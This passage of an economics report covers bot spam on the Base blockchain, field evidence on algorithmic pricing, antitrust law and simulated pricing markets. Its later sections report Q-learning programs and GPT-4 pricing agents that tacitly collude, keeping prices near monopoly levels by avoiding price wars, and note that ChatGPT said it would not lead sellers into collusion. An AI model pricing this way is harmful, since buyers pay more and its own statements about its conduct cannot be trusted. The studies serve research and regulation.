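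Quality matters much more in agent markets than in Lightning routing. Any two nodes that deliver a Lightning payment provide practically the same service, and the secret that the recipient reveals proves to the sender that the money arrived. An agent that buys a web page has no such proof that the text is genuine. We can therefore learn little from Lightning about whether dishonest sellers will drive out honest ones in agent markets.

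We can also learn little from the Lightning Network about how fast agents' prices might move. Hubs that changed their fees less than twice a year had few chances to start a price war or punish a rival. Agents could change their prices every minute, so they could do either within an hour.

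## Automated traders where transactions are cheap

Trading bots on low-fee blockchains pursue profit from second to second, unlike Lightning's hubs. They spend their owners' money without asking, compete with strangers, and pay a small fraction of a cent per attempt. The blockchain records their failed attempts as well as their successful ones. On Base, the main network for x402, failed attempts have at times used more than half of all gas.

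### Why the bots trade blind

Most exchanges on a blockchain are pools, programs that hold two tokens and set a price from the ratio between them. When someone buys a token from one pool, its price rises there but not in the other pools. A bot can then buy the token where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which is called arbitrage. One transaction can carry out both trades, or neither if they would lose money, so the bot risks only the transaction fee. Arbitrage is useful to other traders because it brings the pools' prices closer together.

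On Ethereum, many pending trades are public. A bot can see a large purchase coming, work out the profit on its own computer and send a single transaction. Base hides pending trades to protect users from bots that would trade ahead of them. A bot on Base therefore learned of a trade only when the next block appeared, and for years there was one block every two seconds. By the time a bot saw the trade, another bot had usually taken the profit.

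Many bots on Base therefore send transactions without knowing whether a profitable trade exists. Each transaction reads the prices in dozens of pools, trades if it finds a profit and otherwise stops. Wu and Öz (2026), in *To Wait or To Probe*, compare this to a customer who keeps asking a bookstore whether a rare book has arrived, instead of waiting for the store to update its website.

### 350 failures for 12 cents

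Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) examines one successful arbitrage on Base. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from choosing where transactions go in a block.) The bot made $0.12 and paid $0.02 in fees. For every success, it sent about 350 transactions that found nothing. A simple arbitrage between two pools can take as little as 200,000 gas, but this bot used about 132 million in total per success, roughly 650 times as much. Several other bots were chasing the same profit.

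The owner could still profit if each failure cost less than about 0.03 cents. As in the theory of spam, the sender ignores the harm to everyone else, which here includes higher fees and more work for every computer that processes the blockchain.

Flashbots counted a transaction as spam if it queried exchange prices at least four times and moved no tokens. Across a million blocks on Base in February 2025, spam bots used about 56% of the gas and paid 14% of the fees. Base had been adding capacity, and between November 2024 and February 2025 its total traffic grew from 15 million to 26 million gas per second, but non-spam traffic stayed at about 12 million.

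Flashbots traced where the profits went and found that two operators were behind more than 80% of the spam. The spam had seemed to come from many bots because operators kept switching to new contracts (the blockchain programs that do the trading).

A bot could evade this definition of spam by moving a trivial amount of some token. But Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues reached similar results with a different method in their peer-reviewed study, *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (2025). They identified contracts that had completed a profitable arbitrage, then counted everything sent to them. In the first quarter of 2025, these contracts used 51% of the gas on Base and 55% on Optimism, a similar network, but only 7% on a third, Arbitrum. Only 6.3% of their attempts on Base led to a trade, compared with 12% on Optimism, 52.6% on Arbitrum and 95.8% on Ethereum itself. The researchers put the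 bots' share of Base's fees at 23%, which is higher than Flashbots' figure, probably because they included successful trades.

### Most of the bots lose money

Pahari, Messias and Torres (2026), in *There Will Be Spam*, looked for transactions that changed nothing on the blockchain except by paying their own fee. They found nearly 1.4 billion on Ethereum, Optimism and Base between September 2023 and July 2025. These transactions made up 37% of all transactions on Base, and trading bots sent about 60% of them there. The rest included phishing and failed trades by ordinary users.

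The trading bots on Base succeeded in only 2% of their attempts. Pahari and colleagues found that 82% of the bots made a profit when counting only the fees on successful transactions, but only 28% did when fees on failures were included. Bots that searched blindly for arbitrage lost money as a group. About four-fifths of all profits went to bots that mostly calculated a trade in advance and used the blockchain only to check that it was still worthwhile. These figures are for individual contracts, so an owner with one lucrative contract and ten unprofitable ones could still be ahead.

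Theory predicts low average profits when anyone can join in. The waste is a failure of the market as a whole, because an owner who stopped would only leave the profit to a rival.

Blind searching is also far more wasteful than the alternatives. In Wu and Öz's data for June 2025 to February 2026, blind searchers made 23% of the successful arbitrages on Base but 95% of the 986 million failed attempts. Their failures used almost 20% of Base's gas, while all bots' successful arbitrages used 1.3%.

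### Does spam fill whatever capacity is added?

Base raised its capacity target in steps from 2.5 million to 35 million gas per second. Flashbots argues that bots have an incentive to fill any extra capacity with spam, so ordinary users benefit little. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to test how much of the extra capacity spam fills.

Suppose users' trades create one arbitrage opportunity per block, worth r, at a random moment. Bots send S blind attempts, also at random moments, and the first attempt after the opportunity appears takes it. The opportunity is equally likely to fall before the first attempt, between any two attempts or after the last one. That makes S + 1 possible positions, and the bots miss out in only one of them. Together they can expect to earn r × S/(S + 1), so each attempt earns r/(S + 1) on average. If an attempt costs c,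 bots keep adding attempts until the two are equal:

S = r/c − 1

When an opportunity is worth 12 cents and each attempt costs a tenth of a cent, the bots send 119 attempts. If the cost doubles, they send 59. Once a block has room for all the users' transactions and all 119 attempts, any further capacity stays empty.

If the number of users doubles, their trades create about twice as much arbitrage and the bots send about twice as many attempts. Spam's share of the gas therefore levels off. In the model, it approaches

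k / (k + g)

where g is the minimum price of a unit of gas and k is the value of the arbitrage created by each unit of gas that users consume. If k is a quarter of g, spam settles at 20% of all gas.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Wang and colleagues accept that when capacity grows faster than the number of users, spam takes up a growing share of each increase in capacity. Over 912 days on Base, a 1% increase in the capacity target was associated with a 1.64% increase in spam. When Base cut the target by 29% in June 2025, spam fell by 34% and other traffic by 24%. But their model contradicts the idea that spam will take an ever larger share as more users arrive. Flashbots itself found that non-spam traffic began growing again after February 2025, as speculative trading died down.

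The limit on spam's share depends on arbitrage growing no faster than users' activity. Wang and colleagues estimate that arbitrage profits grew roughly in line with trading on Base but outpaced it on Arbitrum. If that continued, spam's share could keep rising on Arbitrum, so the case for a stable share is stronger for Base.

By Wang and colleagues' measure, spam's share of gas on Base peaked above 50% in early 2025 and was mostly below 10% from March to June 2026. The sharpest fall came after Base introduced a minimum fee.

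### Minimum fees

According to Base's *Configuration Changelog*, the network introduced a minimum fee on December 4, 2025, raised it four times by February 19, 2026, and has not raised it since. Wang and colleagues compared traffic after each change with traffic over an equally long period before it.

| Start date | Minimum fee (first level = 1) | Change in spam gas | Change in other gas |
|---|---|---|---|
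| December 4 | 1 | −40% | +9% |
| December 18 | 2.5 | −55% | +19% |
| January 22 | 5 | +104% | −6% |
| February 2 | 10 | +48% | −6% |
| February 19 | 25 | −20% | −3% |

Spam rose after two of the five steps, possibly because bigger price swings created more arbitrage. Over the whole period, spam's share of gas fell from 27% to about 10%. The evidence from Arbitrum is weaker because other traffic also fell. In the 90 days after Arbitrum doubled its minimum fee in January 2026, spam fell by 23% and other traffic by 16%.

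Everyone who uses the network pays a minimum fee, including people who never send spam. In a reply to Wu and Öz's online summary, one reader calculated that a USDC transfer at Base's current minimum costs 0.038 cents when ether, Ethereum's currency, is at $1,700. The reader proposed raising the minimum tenfold. Wu and Öz agreed that this would eliminate about 95% of the spam in their data. They expected the rest to remain or even grow, because it comes from bots that have already identified a trade and are competing to make it first.

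A tenfold increase would raise the cost of a transfer to 0.38 cents. That is negligible for a $10 purchase but 38% of the price of a one-cent web page. Under x402, the facilitator would have to absorb the extra cost or pass it on. Flashbots lists agents' micropayments among the uses that spam has made too expensive, but a high enough minimum fee would also make them too expensive.

### Ordering by fee

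A network can also order the transactions in each block by fee, with the highest first. Bots that want an early place then have to outbid users who are in a hurry, so both groups pay more. In Wang and colleagues' model, this reduces spam only if many users compete for the early places. Otherwise, bots can pay low fees for later places and take whatever opportunities are left.

Base already ordered transactions by fee when spam was at its worst, so fee ordering is not enough on its own. It did push some of the spam toward the end of blocks, as the first half of each block contained 42% of it from January 2024 to June 2025. Solmaz and colleagues suggest that Arbitrum had less spam partly because it processed transactions in order of arrival, so bots couldn't choose a cheap place at the end of a block. But Arbitrum also had a minimum fee and faster blocks, so the comparison doesn't show which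 kind of ordering works better.

Faster blocks give bots fresher information, so they have less reason to search blindly. In July 2025, Base began dividing its blocks into slices of a fifth of a second, with little room for heavy transactions in the early slices. Wu and Öz found that the number of blind searchers fell from 782 in the four weeks before the change to 157 in the four weeks after. Their failed attempts still rose slightly, from 68.4 million to 70.5 million, because the remaining bots tried far more often. The change made broad searches less competitive but did not charge bots for searching frequently. In November 2026, Base replaced the slices with full blocks at the same interval.

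### Auctions

In an auction, bots bid for the right to trade immediately after a particular user. The winner pays, and the losing bids never reach the blockchain. Ethereum has had such auctions for years, and Pahari and colleagues found that only 2.6% of its transactions changed nothing. Ethereum's fees are also much higher, so the auctions alone don't explain the low share.

The winning bot pays the direct cost, but bots need to see pending trades to bid on them, so users risk having bots trade ahead of them. Flashbots proposes running the bots inside secure hardware that lets them trade after a user but not before. Auctions also take time, which limits how fast a network can produce blocks.

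Flashbots builds such auctions, so it has an interest in presenting them as necessary. Other researchers have confirmed its main finding about the scale of spam, but spam fell after Base introduced a minimum fee, which suggests that auctions aren't the only solution. The best argument for auctions is that they could replace the races between well-informed bots, which higher fees wouldn't stop. But Arbitrum auctions access to a fast lane, and about 22% of the transactions that use it still fail, according to research that Wu and Öz cite.

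A network's operator may be slow to adopt any of these remedies. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure*, a summary of Wang and colleagues' model, points out that spam never reduces the operator's fee income and often increases it. Operators gain most in the conditions that hurt users most. A service that charges a fee on every agent payment has a similar reason to tolerate fake purchases.

### What sellers to AI agents can expect

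Sellers of agent services are more exposed than Base in one respect, because a bot on Base pays for every failed attempt, while an x402 buyer can ask for a price for free. Suppose a seller spends a hundredth of a cent answering each price request and receives 350 requests for every one-cent sale. Answering them costs 3.5 cents per sale, so the seller loses money even if the page being sold costs nothing to supply. Free trials and unpaid deliveries could cost more, because the seller has to do the work.

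The same remedies partly work here. A seller could charge for quotes, but then an honest agent that compares twenty sellers pays twenty times. Publishing prices is cheaper and removes most of the reason to ask. A seller can also limit how many requests each caller makes, but this works poorly when callers can change their names. An auction would make sense only for something scarce, such as the last hour of computing time on a busy machine.

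The comparison with arbitrage is weakest on scarcity. Only one bot can take an arbitrage profit, so bots have to race for it. A seller can supply the same web page to thousands of agents, so none of them gains anything by asking 350 times. Repeated requests are more likely where being first is profitable, for example when a seller briefly offers a discount or sells news that moves share prices.

The bots are also much simpler than AI agents. One bot on Optimism sent the same instructions more than seven million times, according to Solmaz and colleagues. An agent that spent a tenth of a cent on a language model for every attempt would pay 35 cents for 350 failed attempts and earn 12 cents. A capable agent would probably notice the loss and write a simple bot to do the searching.

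## Pricing algorithms in real markets

Retailers have used pricing programs for more than a decade. Unlike trading bots, which compete with one another for profit, these programs quote prices to customers. Many of them follow rules that a person chose, but field studies of them can still show whether leaving prices to software made real customers pay more.

### Fuel prices in Germany

Since 2013, German fuel stations have had to report every price change to a government office immediately, and apps use these reports to help drivers find cheap fuel. The government introduced the rule because it was worried about tacit collusion, but the rule also gave every station a live record of its rivals' prices. Pricing software that learns from such records became widely available around 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this software raised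 stations' margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price.

No public list shows which stations use the software, so the researchers had to infer it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, describe the method in a summary with the same title. The researchers looked for abrupt changes in four aspects of a station's pricing: how often it changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, how strongly it responded to the cost of crude oil, and how strongly it responded to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these had their sharpest change within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

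Comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading, because a new manager might both buy the software and raise margins in other ways. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A head office that subsidizes the software does so for all its stations, whatever is happening at any one of them. With this correction, the researchers estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average.

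Only stations with local rivals increased their margins after adopting the software. If it had merely predicted demand better, margins should have risen at stations without rivals too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where every station adopted the software and didn't rise where only some did.

In a 2021 draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues found that margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted pricing programs. By then, stations had become more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive of two stations had also become less likely to undercut the cheaper one. The researchers conclude that the programs learned that undercutting is unprofitable when the rival follows at once. In the condition for collusion, this means that U, the profit from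 undercutting, had shrunk.

This study is the best field evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but it is less convincing about how the software does so. One of the four habits used to identify adopters is how fast a station reacts to rivals, so a station whose owner started watching the neighbors closely could be mistaken for an adopter. The correction by brand also fails if a head office changed its pricing policy in other ways at the same time. The draft used three habits instead of four and classed about 30% of stations as adopters, but its estimate for pairs of stations that both adopted was 38%, close to the published figure. The main result therefore doesn't seem to depend on the exact definition of an adopter.

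The researchers also don't know whose software each station used. Harrington (2024) points out that many German stations adopted a program from one supplier, a2i Systems. If two neighbors bought the same program, its design might explain the high margins even if neither copy learned anything about the other. The one-year delay fits learning better, though a supplier could have updated its program during that year. Clark and Ershov call for a census of the software to settle this. They know of no direct evidence that any supplier or fuel brand acted illegally.

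### Undercutting and resetting on Amazon

Many sellers can offer the same product on Amazon, but Amazon puts only one of them behind the main purchase button, and about 82% of sales go through that button. A low price is the best way to win that position. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, checked 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes over four months. They looked for sellers who had changed a price at least 20 times and whose prices closely followed the lowest price, the second-lowest or Amazon's own.

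The study found 543 such sellers. They made up only 2.4% of all sellers, but 38% of those who changed the price of any product at least 20 times. Lowering that minimum to ten changes would have raised the count to 918. Nobody could confirm that these sellers used software, and the method would miss a program that ignores rivals' prices.

The suspected pricing programs didn't always undercut rivals. One seller would go as low as $12 but usually charged up to 40% more, because it only matched the cheapest rival's price. Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether the software raised prices overall.

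*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2025) found that sellers who began using repricing tools cut their own prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. This is the price war that theory predicts when sellers undercut one another quickly. The companies that sell the tools then offered a way out, called resetting.

Suppose two sellers of the same shoe each undercut the other by ten cents, but neither goes below $50. The price soon reaches $50 and stays there. Now suppose one seller goes back to $60 whenever the price reaches $52. The other seller still undercuts by ten cents, so it raises its price to $59.90. The price then drifts down to $52 and the cycle repeats, with an average price of about $56. The seller who resets loses customers only until the other follows, and some sellers reset in the middle of the night, when they have few sales to lose.

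Where a seller adopted resetting and had fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. If a product's price had first fallen by 9.67%, this rise would bring it back to about where it was before the software arrived (0.9033 × 1.114 ≈ 1.006), and buyers would lose the benefit of the price war. Prices could rise further, since in Musolff's model the average price over a cycle can reach what a monopolist would charge. But price cycles were still rare in the data, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

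Resetting is a menu setting that requires no learning or secret agreement. It works because the other seller's program automatically follows the price change. An AI agent selling web pages could easily think of the same trick, and trying it would lose the agent only a minute of sales.

### Why different speeds raise prices

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices of allergy medicines from their five largest online retailers. Two retailers changed prices within the hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30% more. Slow retailers may have other reasons to charge more, such as loyal customers, but Brown and MacKay show that the difference in speed is enough to raise every retailer's prices.

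Suppose two websites sell share-price data that costs nothing to supply. With prices in cents, each sells this many queries a day:

168 − 2 × own price + rival's price

The most profitable reply to a rival's price of p cents is (168 + p)/4 cents. If both sites set prices at the same time, each charges 56 cents, because (168 + 56)/4 = 56.

Now suppose one site can change its price only on Sundays, while the other reacts immediately. The slow site knows that the fast one will reply to any price p with (168 + p)/4. Its daily revenue is therefore

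p × (168 − 2p + (168 + p)/4) = p × (210 − 1.75p)

which is highest at 60 cents. The fast site replies with 57.

| | Price, both set at once | Daily profit | Price, different speeds | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow site | 56 cents | $62.72 | 60 cents | $63.00 |
| Fast site | 56 cents | $62.72 | 57 cents | $64.98 |

Both sites earn more and their customers pay more. The slow site has little to gain from cutting its price, because the fast site will cut its price too and the slow site won't win many customers. Neither site punishes the other or gives up profit now for more later. The effect is much smaller than under full collusion, where both would charge 84 cents.

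Using a demand model fitted to the five retailers, Brown and MacKay estimate that the software raises average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. These figures come from a simulation, because nobody observed the same retailers without the software. Brown and MacKay also show that if every seller uses a formula based on its rivals' prices, prices can in theory reach the collusive level, even without threats of punishment.

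An Australian antitrust case over fuel prices provides some support from outside online retail. Competing fuel retailers had been sharing detailed price data through a common service, and one of them lost access under a settlement. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) found in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that competition then weakened. The retailer without the data could no longer react quickly, which made its prices a commitment, like those of the slow website. Taking data away from one seller can therefore weaken competition, even if sharing the data was harmful.

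### The $23 million book about flies

In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were asking more than $1 million for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Their prices were $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011). One seller, profnath, was setting its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook, which was setting its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by

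0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

After ten rounds, bordeebook's price would be $2,198,177.95 × 1.2684¹⁰, or about $23.7 million. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that the actual price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day, profnath cut its price to $106.23 and bordeebook's fell to $134.97, according to AskWoody.

Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered one, which would explain the markup. Each seller's rule makes sense on its own, but together they drove prices up because the product of the two multipliers was greater than one. If each seller had charged 0.99 times the other's price, prices would have fallen by about 2% per round and halved in 35 rounds.

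The price takes about 51 rounds to climb from $134.97 to its peak, which is seven weeks at one round a day or less than a minute at one round a second. The harm was small because used copies cost $35.54 and nobody is known to have paid the high price. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the climb, so this was closer to a software bug than to a market failure that would remain after each agent was fixed.

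The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, had a similar feedback loop, but with real trades. According to a joint report by the US securities and futures regulators, an investment firm used a program to sell $4.1 billion of stock index futures at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly traded them with each other, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. A five-second halt in trading broke the loop, and prices recovered. Researchers still disagree about how much the firm's order contributed to the crash.

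### Why the law looks for an agreement

US law bans any "contract, combination or conspiracy" that restrains trade. EU law bans agreements between competitors and also "concerted practices", a looser kind of deliberate coordination. Neither law makes a high price illegal in itself. Sellers who agree on prices are not protected by using software to set them, and Chen and colleagues note that the US Justice Department successfully prosecuted people who used algorithms to fix prices on Amazon. But two sellers who each decide, without any contact, that price cuts aren't worth it have usually broken no law.

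One reason for this rule is that high prices can have innocent causes. Two stations may both charge more because their costs have risen. It would also be hard to order a company to ignore its competitors' prices when setting its own. Clark and Ershov add that authorities can't see the pricing strategies in people's heads, so they look for messages and meetings. They conclude that in most countries, a company that adopts pricing software on its own wouldn't violate competition law, even if prices rise as a result.

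*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that the law could tolerate tacit collusion because people find it difficult to sustain without talking. That justification no longer works if AI agents find it easy. Tacit collusion between people often breaks down, which has limited how much the law's tolerance costs buyers. The same tolerance could cost them much more if software kept prices high reliably. That difference could justify banning a program from following a rival's price, even though a human manager may legally do so.

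Software does give authorities one new kind of evidence, because they can rerun a pricing program but not a manager's decisions. They can put the program in a simulated market, cut a rival's price and see how it responds. Clark and Ershov suggest testing programs this way before companies use them. The 2026 paper proposes something similar for AI agents, which would need a certificate based on their behavior before they could set prices. It treats the agents' written reasoning as too unreliable for this purpose.

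Tests for punishment would still miss the effect of different pricing speeds. MacKay (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, treats this as a separate kind of harm, because consumers pay more even though the sellers are competing. Laws against collusion therefore don't cover it.

### RealPage and the new state laws

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Tenants and later the Justice Department sued, claiming that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their rents and leases, which its software used to recommend rents to all of them. Lawyers call this arrangement hub-and-spoke, with the supplier as the hub and its customers as the spokes. The claim fits existing law much better than tacit collusion does, because contracts and data transfers leave records that a court can examine.

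Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old, and must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts. A court-appointed monitor checks that it complies. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and no court has decided how much the software raised rents.

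Competitors don't break US law just by sharing a supplier. In August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The licenses didn't require the hotels to share confidential information with one another or to accept the recommended prices. In 2016, the EU's highest court took a stricter view of a different arrangement, an online booking system that had capped travel agents' discounts. It ruled that agents who knew about the cap and didn't distance themselves from it could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice.

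Two US states have since gone further. A California law in force since January 2026 covers any pricing method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data. It bans using such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans coercing anyone to follow the method's recommendations. It also makes suing easier, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently. New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to housing. It bans software that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents to them, and landlords can be liable if they recklessly follow the recommendations.

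Neither law makes it illegal for an agent to read rivals' public prices and set a high price on its own. Keppo and colleagues quote a senior Justice Department official who warned in 2025 of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement", but US law still requires proof of an agreement. In 2018, a German government advisory commission suggested that if evidence of harm emerged, companies accused of collusion might have to prove that their algorithms hadn't contributed. It also suggested extending liability to the software's suppliers.

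### When many sellers run the same model

Fisher (2025) notes that people use "algorithmic collusion" to mean several different things. Field evidence suggests that software can raise prices in three ways, one of which isn't collusion.

| Cause of high prices | Best field evidence | What it requires | Usual position in US and EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned punishment | German fuel stations | Programs that match price cuts quickly | Legal without an agreement |
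| Different speeds | Online allergy medicines | Some sellers that can't react quickly | Legal |
| A common supplier | RealPage, perhaps German fuel stations | One program that sets or recommends rivals' prices | Illegal if it carries out an agreement or shares confidential data for one |

If twenty scraping services all used the same language model to set prices, differences in how often they reprice would be the least likely cause of high prices, since all twenty could reprice every minute. Some might do so less often to save money on running the model, but the effect would probably be modest, as it was for allergy medicines.

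AI agents could learn by trial and error much faster than the fuel stations in Germany. A station that changes its price ten times a day makes 3,650 changes in a year, while an agent that reprices every minute makes as many in about two and a half days. But language models may not need this practice, because their training data includes a lot of writing about price wars.

A shared model resembles a common supplier, but the company behind it doesn't normally pool its customers' confidential sales data or recommend prices to them as a group, as RealPage allegedly did. The sellers share a way of reasoning instead. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) explains that when rivals use similar training data or pre-trained models, their predictions can become correlated, which makes each rival's prices easier to anticipate. According to an opinion piece in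 The Sling, Amazon's repricing tools already behave alike despite coming from different suppliers, because they follow common strategies such as matching a price without undercutting it.

The most likely cause is therefore a mixture that the law handles badly. From the first day, copies of one model could set prices as if the others would match any cut, without a year of learning, an exchange of data or a contract between sellers. Legally, this would resemble the Las Vegas hotels case more than the RealPage case.

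No field study has yet tested this with language models. The existing studies also found the largest price increases where there were only two or three fuel stations, or fewer than six serious competitors on Amazon. A scraping service is much easier to start than a fuel station. If a newcomer uses a simple program that always charges 1.2 cents, the twenty services can't keep their price at three cents for long unless buyers fail to find the newcomer or don't trust it.

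## Experiments with pricing agents that cannot communicate

In a small simulated market, researchers can choose every seller's pricing program, which they can't do when they study real fuel stations. They can also run the same market dozens of times. If they change one thing and prices move, they know the cause. In the experiments below, sellers can't send messages, so any collusion has to be tacit.

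### The standard market

Two sellers offer similar products that each cost $1 to supply. In every round, both set a price at the same time, and a formula divides 100 potential buyers between them:

sales of seller 1 = 100 × w₁ / (w₁ + w₂ + 1), where w = e^((2 − price) / 0.25)

The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. Each seller then sees both prices, along with its own sales and profit, before the next round begins.

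At the competitive price of $1.47, each seller earns a profit of $22.29 per round. At the monopoly price of $1.92, which a single owner of both sellers would charge, each earns $33.75. But a seller that cuts its price to $1.66 while the other stays at $1.92 earns about $41 in that round. With these profits, the condition for collusion in the theory section requires a discount factor of only about 0.39.

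The usual measure of collusion is how far prices have moved from the competitive level toward the monopoly level:

(average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

An average price of $1.70 gives 50% on the price measure. Some researchers use profits instead of prices, which gives higher figures because the first part of a price rise brings most of the extra profit. At $1.70, the sellers already earn 71% of that extra profit. When prices go above the monopoly level, the price measure passes 100% but profits fall.

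### Programs that learned to punish and forgive

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, filled this market with programs that use Q-learning, a form of learning by trial and error. Such a program starts out knowing nothing about demand or competition. It keeps a table with a row for each situation, here the 225 possible pairs of prices in the last round, and a column for each of the 15 prices it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After every round, the program corrects one cell:

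new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate in the next row)

Suppose the old estimate is $600, the program makes $33, and the best estimate in the row for the new prices is $620. The new estimate is then $603.30. If a price cut starts a price war, the next row holds lower estimates, so the estimate for cutting the price gradually falls too. The program picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate.

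Over 1,000 repetitions of the main experiment, the programs ended up with 85% of the extra profit on average. If both sellers charge the same price, that corresponds to a price of about $1.77. The share fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might not have learned that undercutting is profitable. To test this, the researchers took pairs of programs that had finished learning, forced one to cut its price for a single round, and then let both set prices as usual. When both had been charging $1.78, the other program typically responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, to $1.54. Both then raised their prices step by step, and in most cases returned to the old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

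Nobody had programmed the agents to answer a price cut with cuts of their own, or to raise prices again afterwards. They probably learned to raise prices again because programs that experiment keep cutting prices by chance, and a pair that never did so would have stayed in a price war.

### Slow learning and possible mistakes

With typical settings, learning took about 850,000 rounds, which is 19 months at one price change a minute, and the program charges many random prices during that time. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start rising much earlier and that a company could train its program in a simulation first. But the training transferred badly when the researchers gave trained programs new partners. The share of extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

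A second dispute is whether the programs collude or just learn badly. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) lists several studies in which prices stay high because the programs explored too little. In others, the result depends on whether a program also learns from prices it didn't charge. In an older experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, programs restricted output most when they had no memory of past rounds, even though a seller that can't remember a rival's cheating can't punish it.

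Calvano and colleagues checked for this and found that their programs priced close to the competitive level when they had no memory or cared only about the current round. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and amount of exploration, the average share of extra profit stayed between 70% and 90%. In the main experiment, the programs earned only 0.2% less than they would have with the best possible reply to their rival. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply to one group of critics, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how the programs explore, and maintain that those exploring at random learn genuine collusion.

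The forced price cut is good evidence that the high prices were not a mistake, but only for Q-learning programs. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven other learning methods in a harsher market, where the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 possible pairings had reached competitive prices. Results from Q-learning are therefore a poor guide to how pricing software behaves in general.

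### Language models that avoid price wars

Language models can set prices without this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers over 300 rounds. Each agent received a record of up to 100 past rounds and the notes it had written for itself in the previous round. It wasn't given the demand formula or told that its rival was also a program.

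Both agents received an instruction to maximize long-run profit, which had one of two endings. The first ending told them to explore different strategies but not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged riskier experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither ending mentioned collusion. Over 21 runs with each, the first led to profits close to a monopoly's, and sometimes to prices above the monopoly level. The second led to an average price of $1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

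The second ending told the agents nothing new, since agents given the first ending consistently agreed, when the researchers asked, that a lower price sells more. A seller's choice of words could therefore raise or lower its customers' prices, and a lawyer would be unlikely to check that wording. Asking the model wouldn't reveal the problem either, since ChatGPT told the researchers in 2024 that it wouldn't lead a seller into collusion.

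The agents' notes may explain why prices stayed high. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one. To test whether such notes affect prices, the researchers went back to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent set its price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of 3.9 cents. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by 3.8 cents. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

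The agents actually punished price cuts much less than the Q-learning programs did. With the first ending, when one seller's price was 10 cents lower, the other's was about one cent lower in the next round, and the effect faded quickly. If both sellers charge $1.80 and one drops to $1.70 for a round, it gains about $2.80, while a response of that size would cost it only about $1.10 over the following rounds. This calculation is rough, because a large, sudden cut might provoke a stronger response than the ordinary price changes in the data. But it suggests that prices stayed high more because the agents expected a price war than because one occurred, and that an agent willing to try a price cut might have found it profitable.

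Newer models still do this. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first ending, the average price was $1.79.

### Unequal agents and larger markets

Keppo and colleagues tested whether collusion persists when the sellers differ. They used a small open model from the DeepSeek-R1 family and ran each market ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds each time. Each agent's instructions included its discount factor, which was 0.95 for patient agents and zero for short-sighted ones.

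The paper compares every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but with more sellers the competitive price is lower and the monopoly price is higher. The last column below corrects for this by applying the demand formula to the actual number of sellers.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Share of the gap to the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% | 73% |
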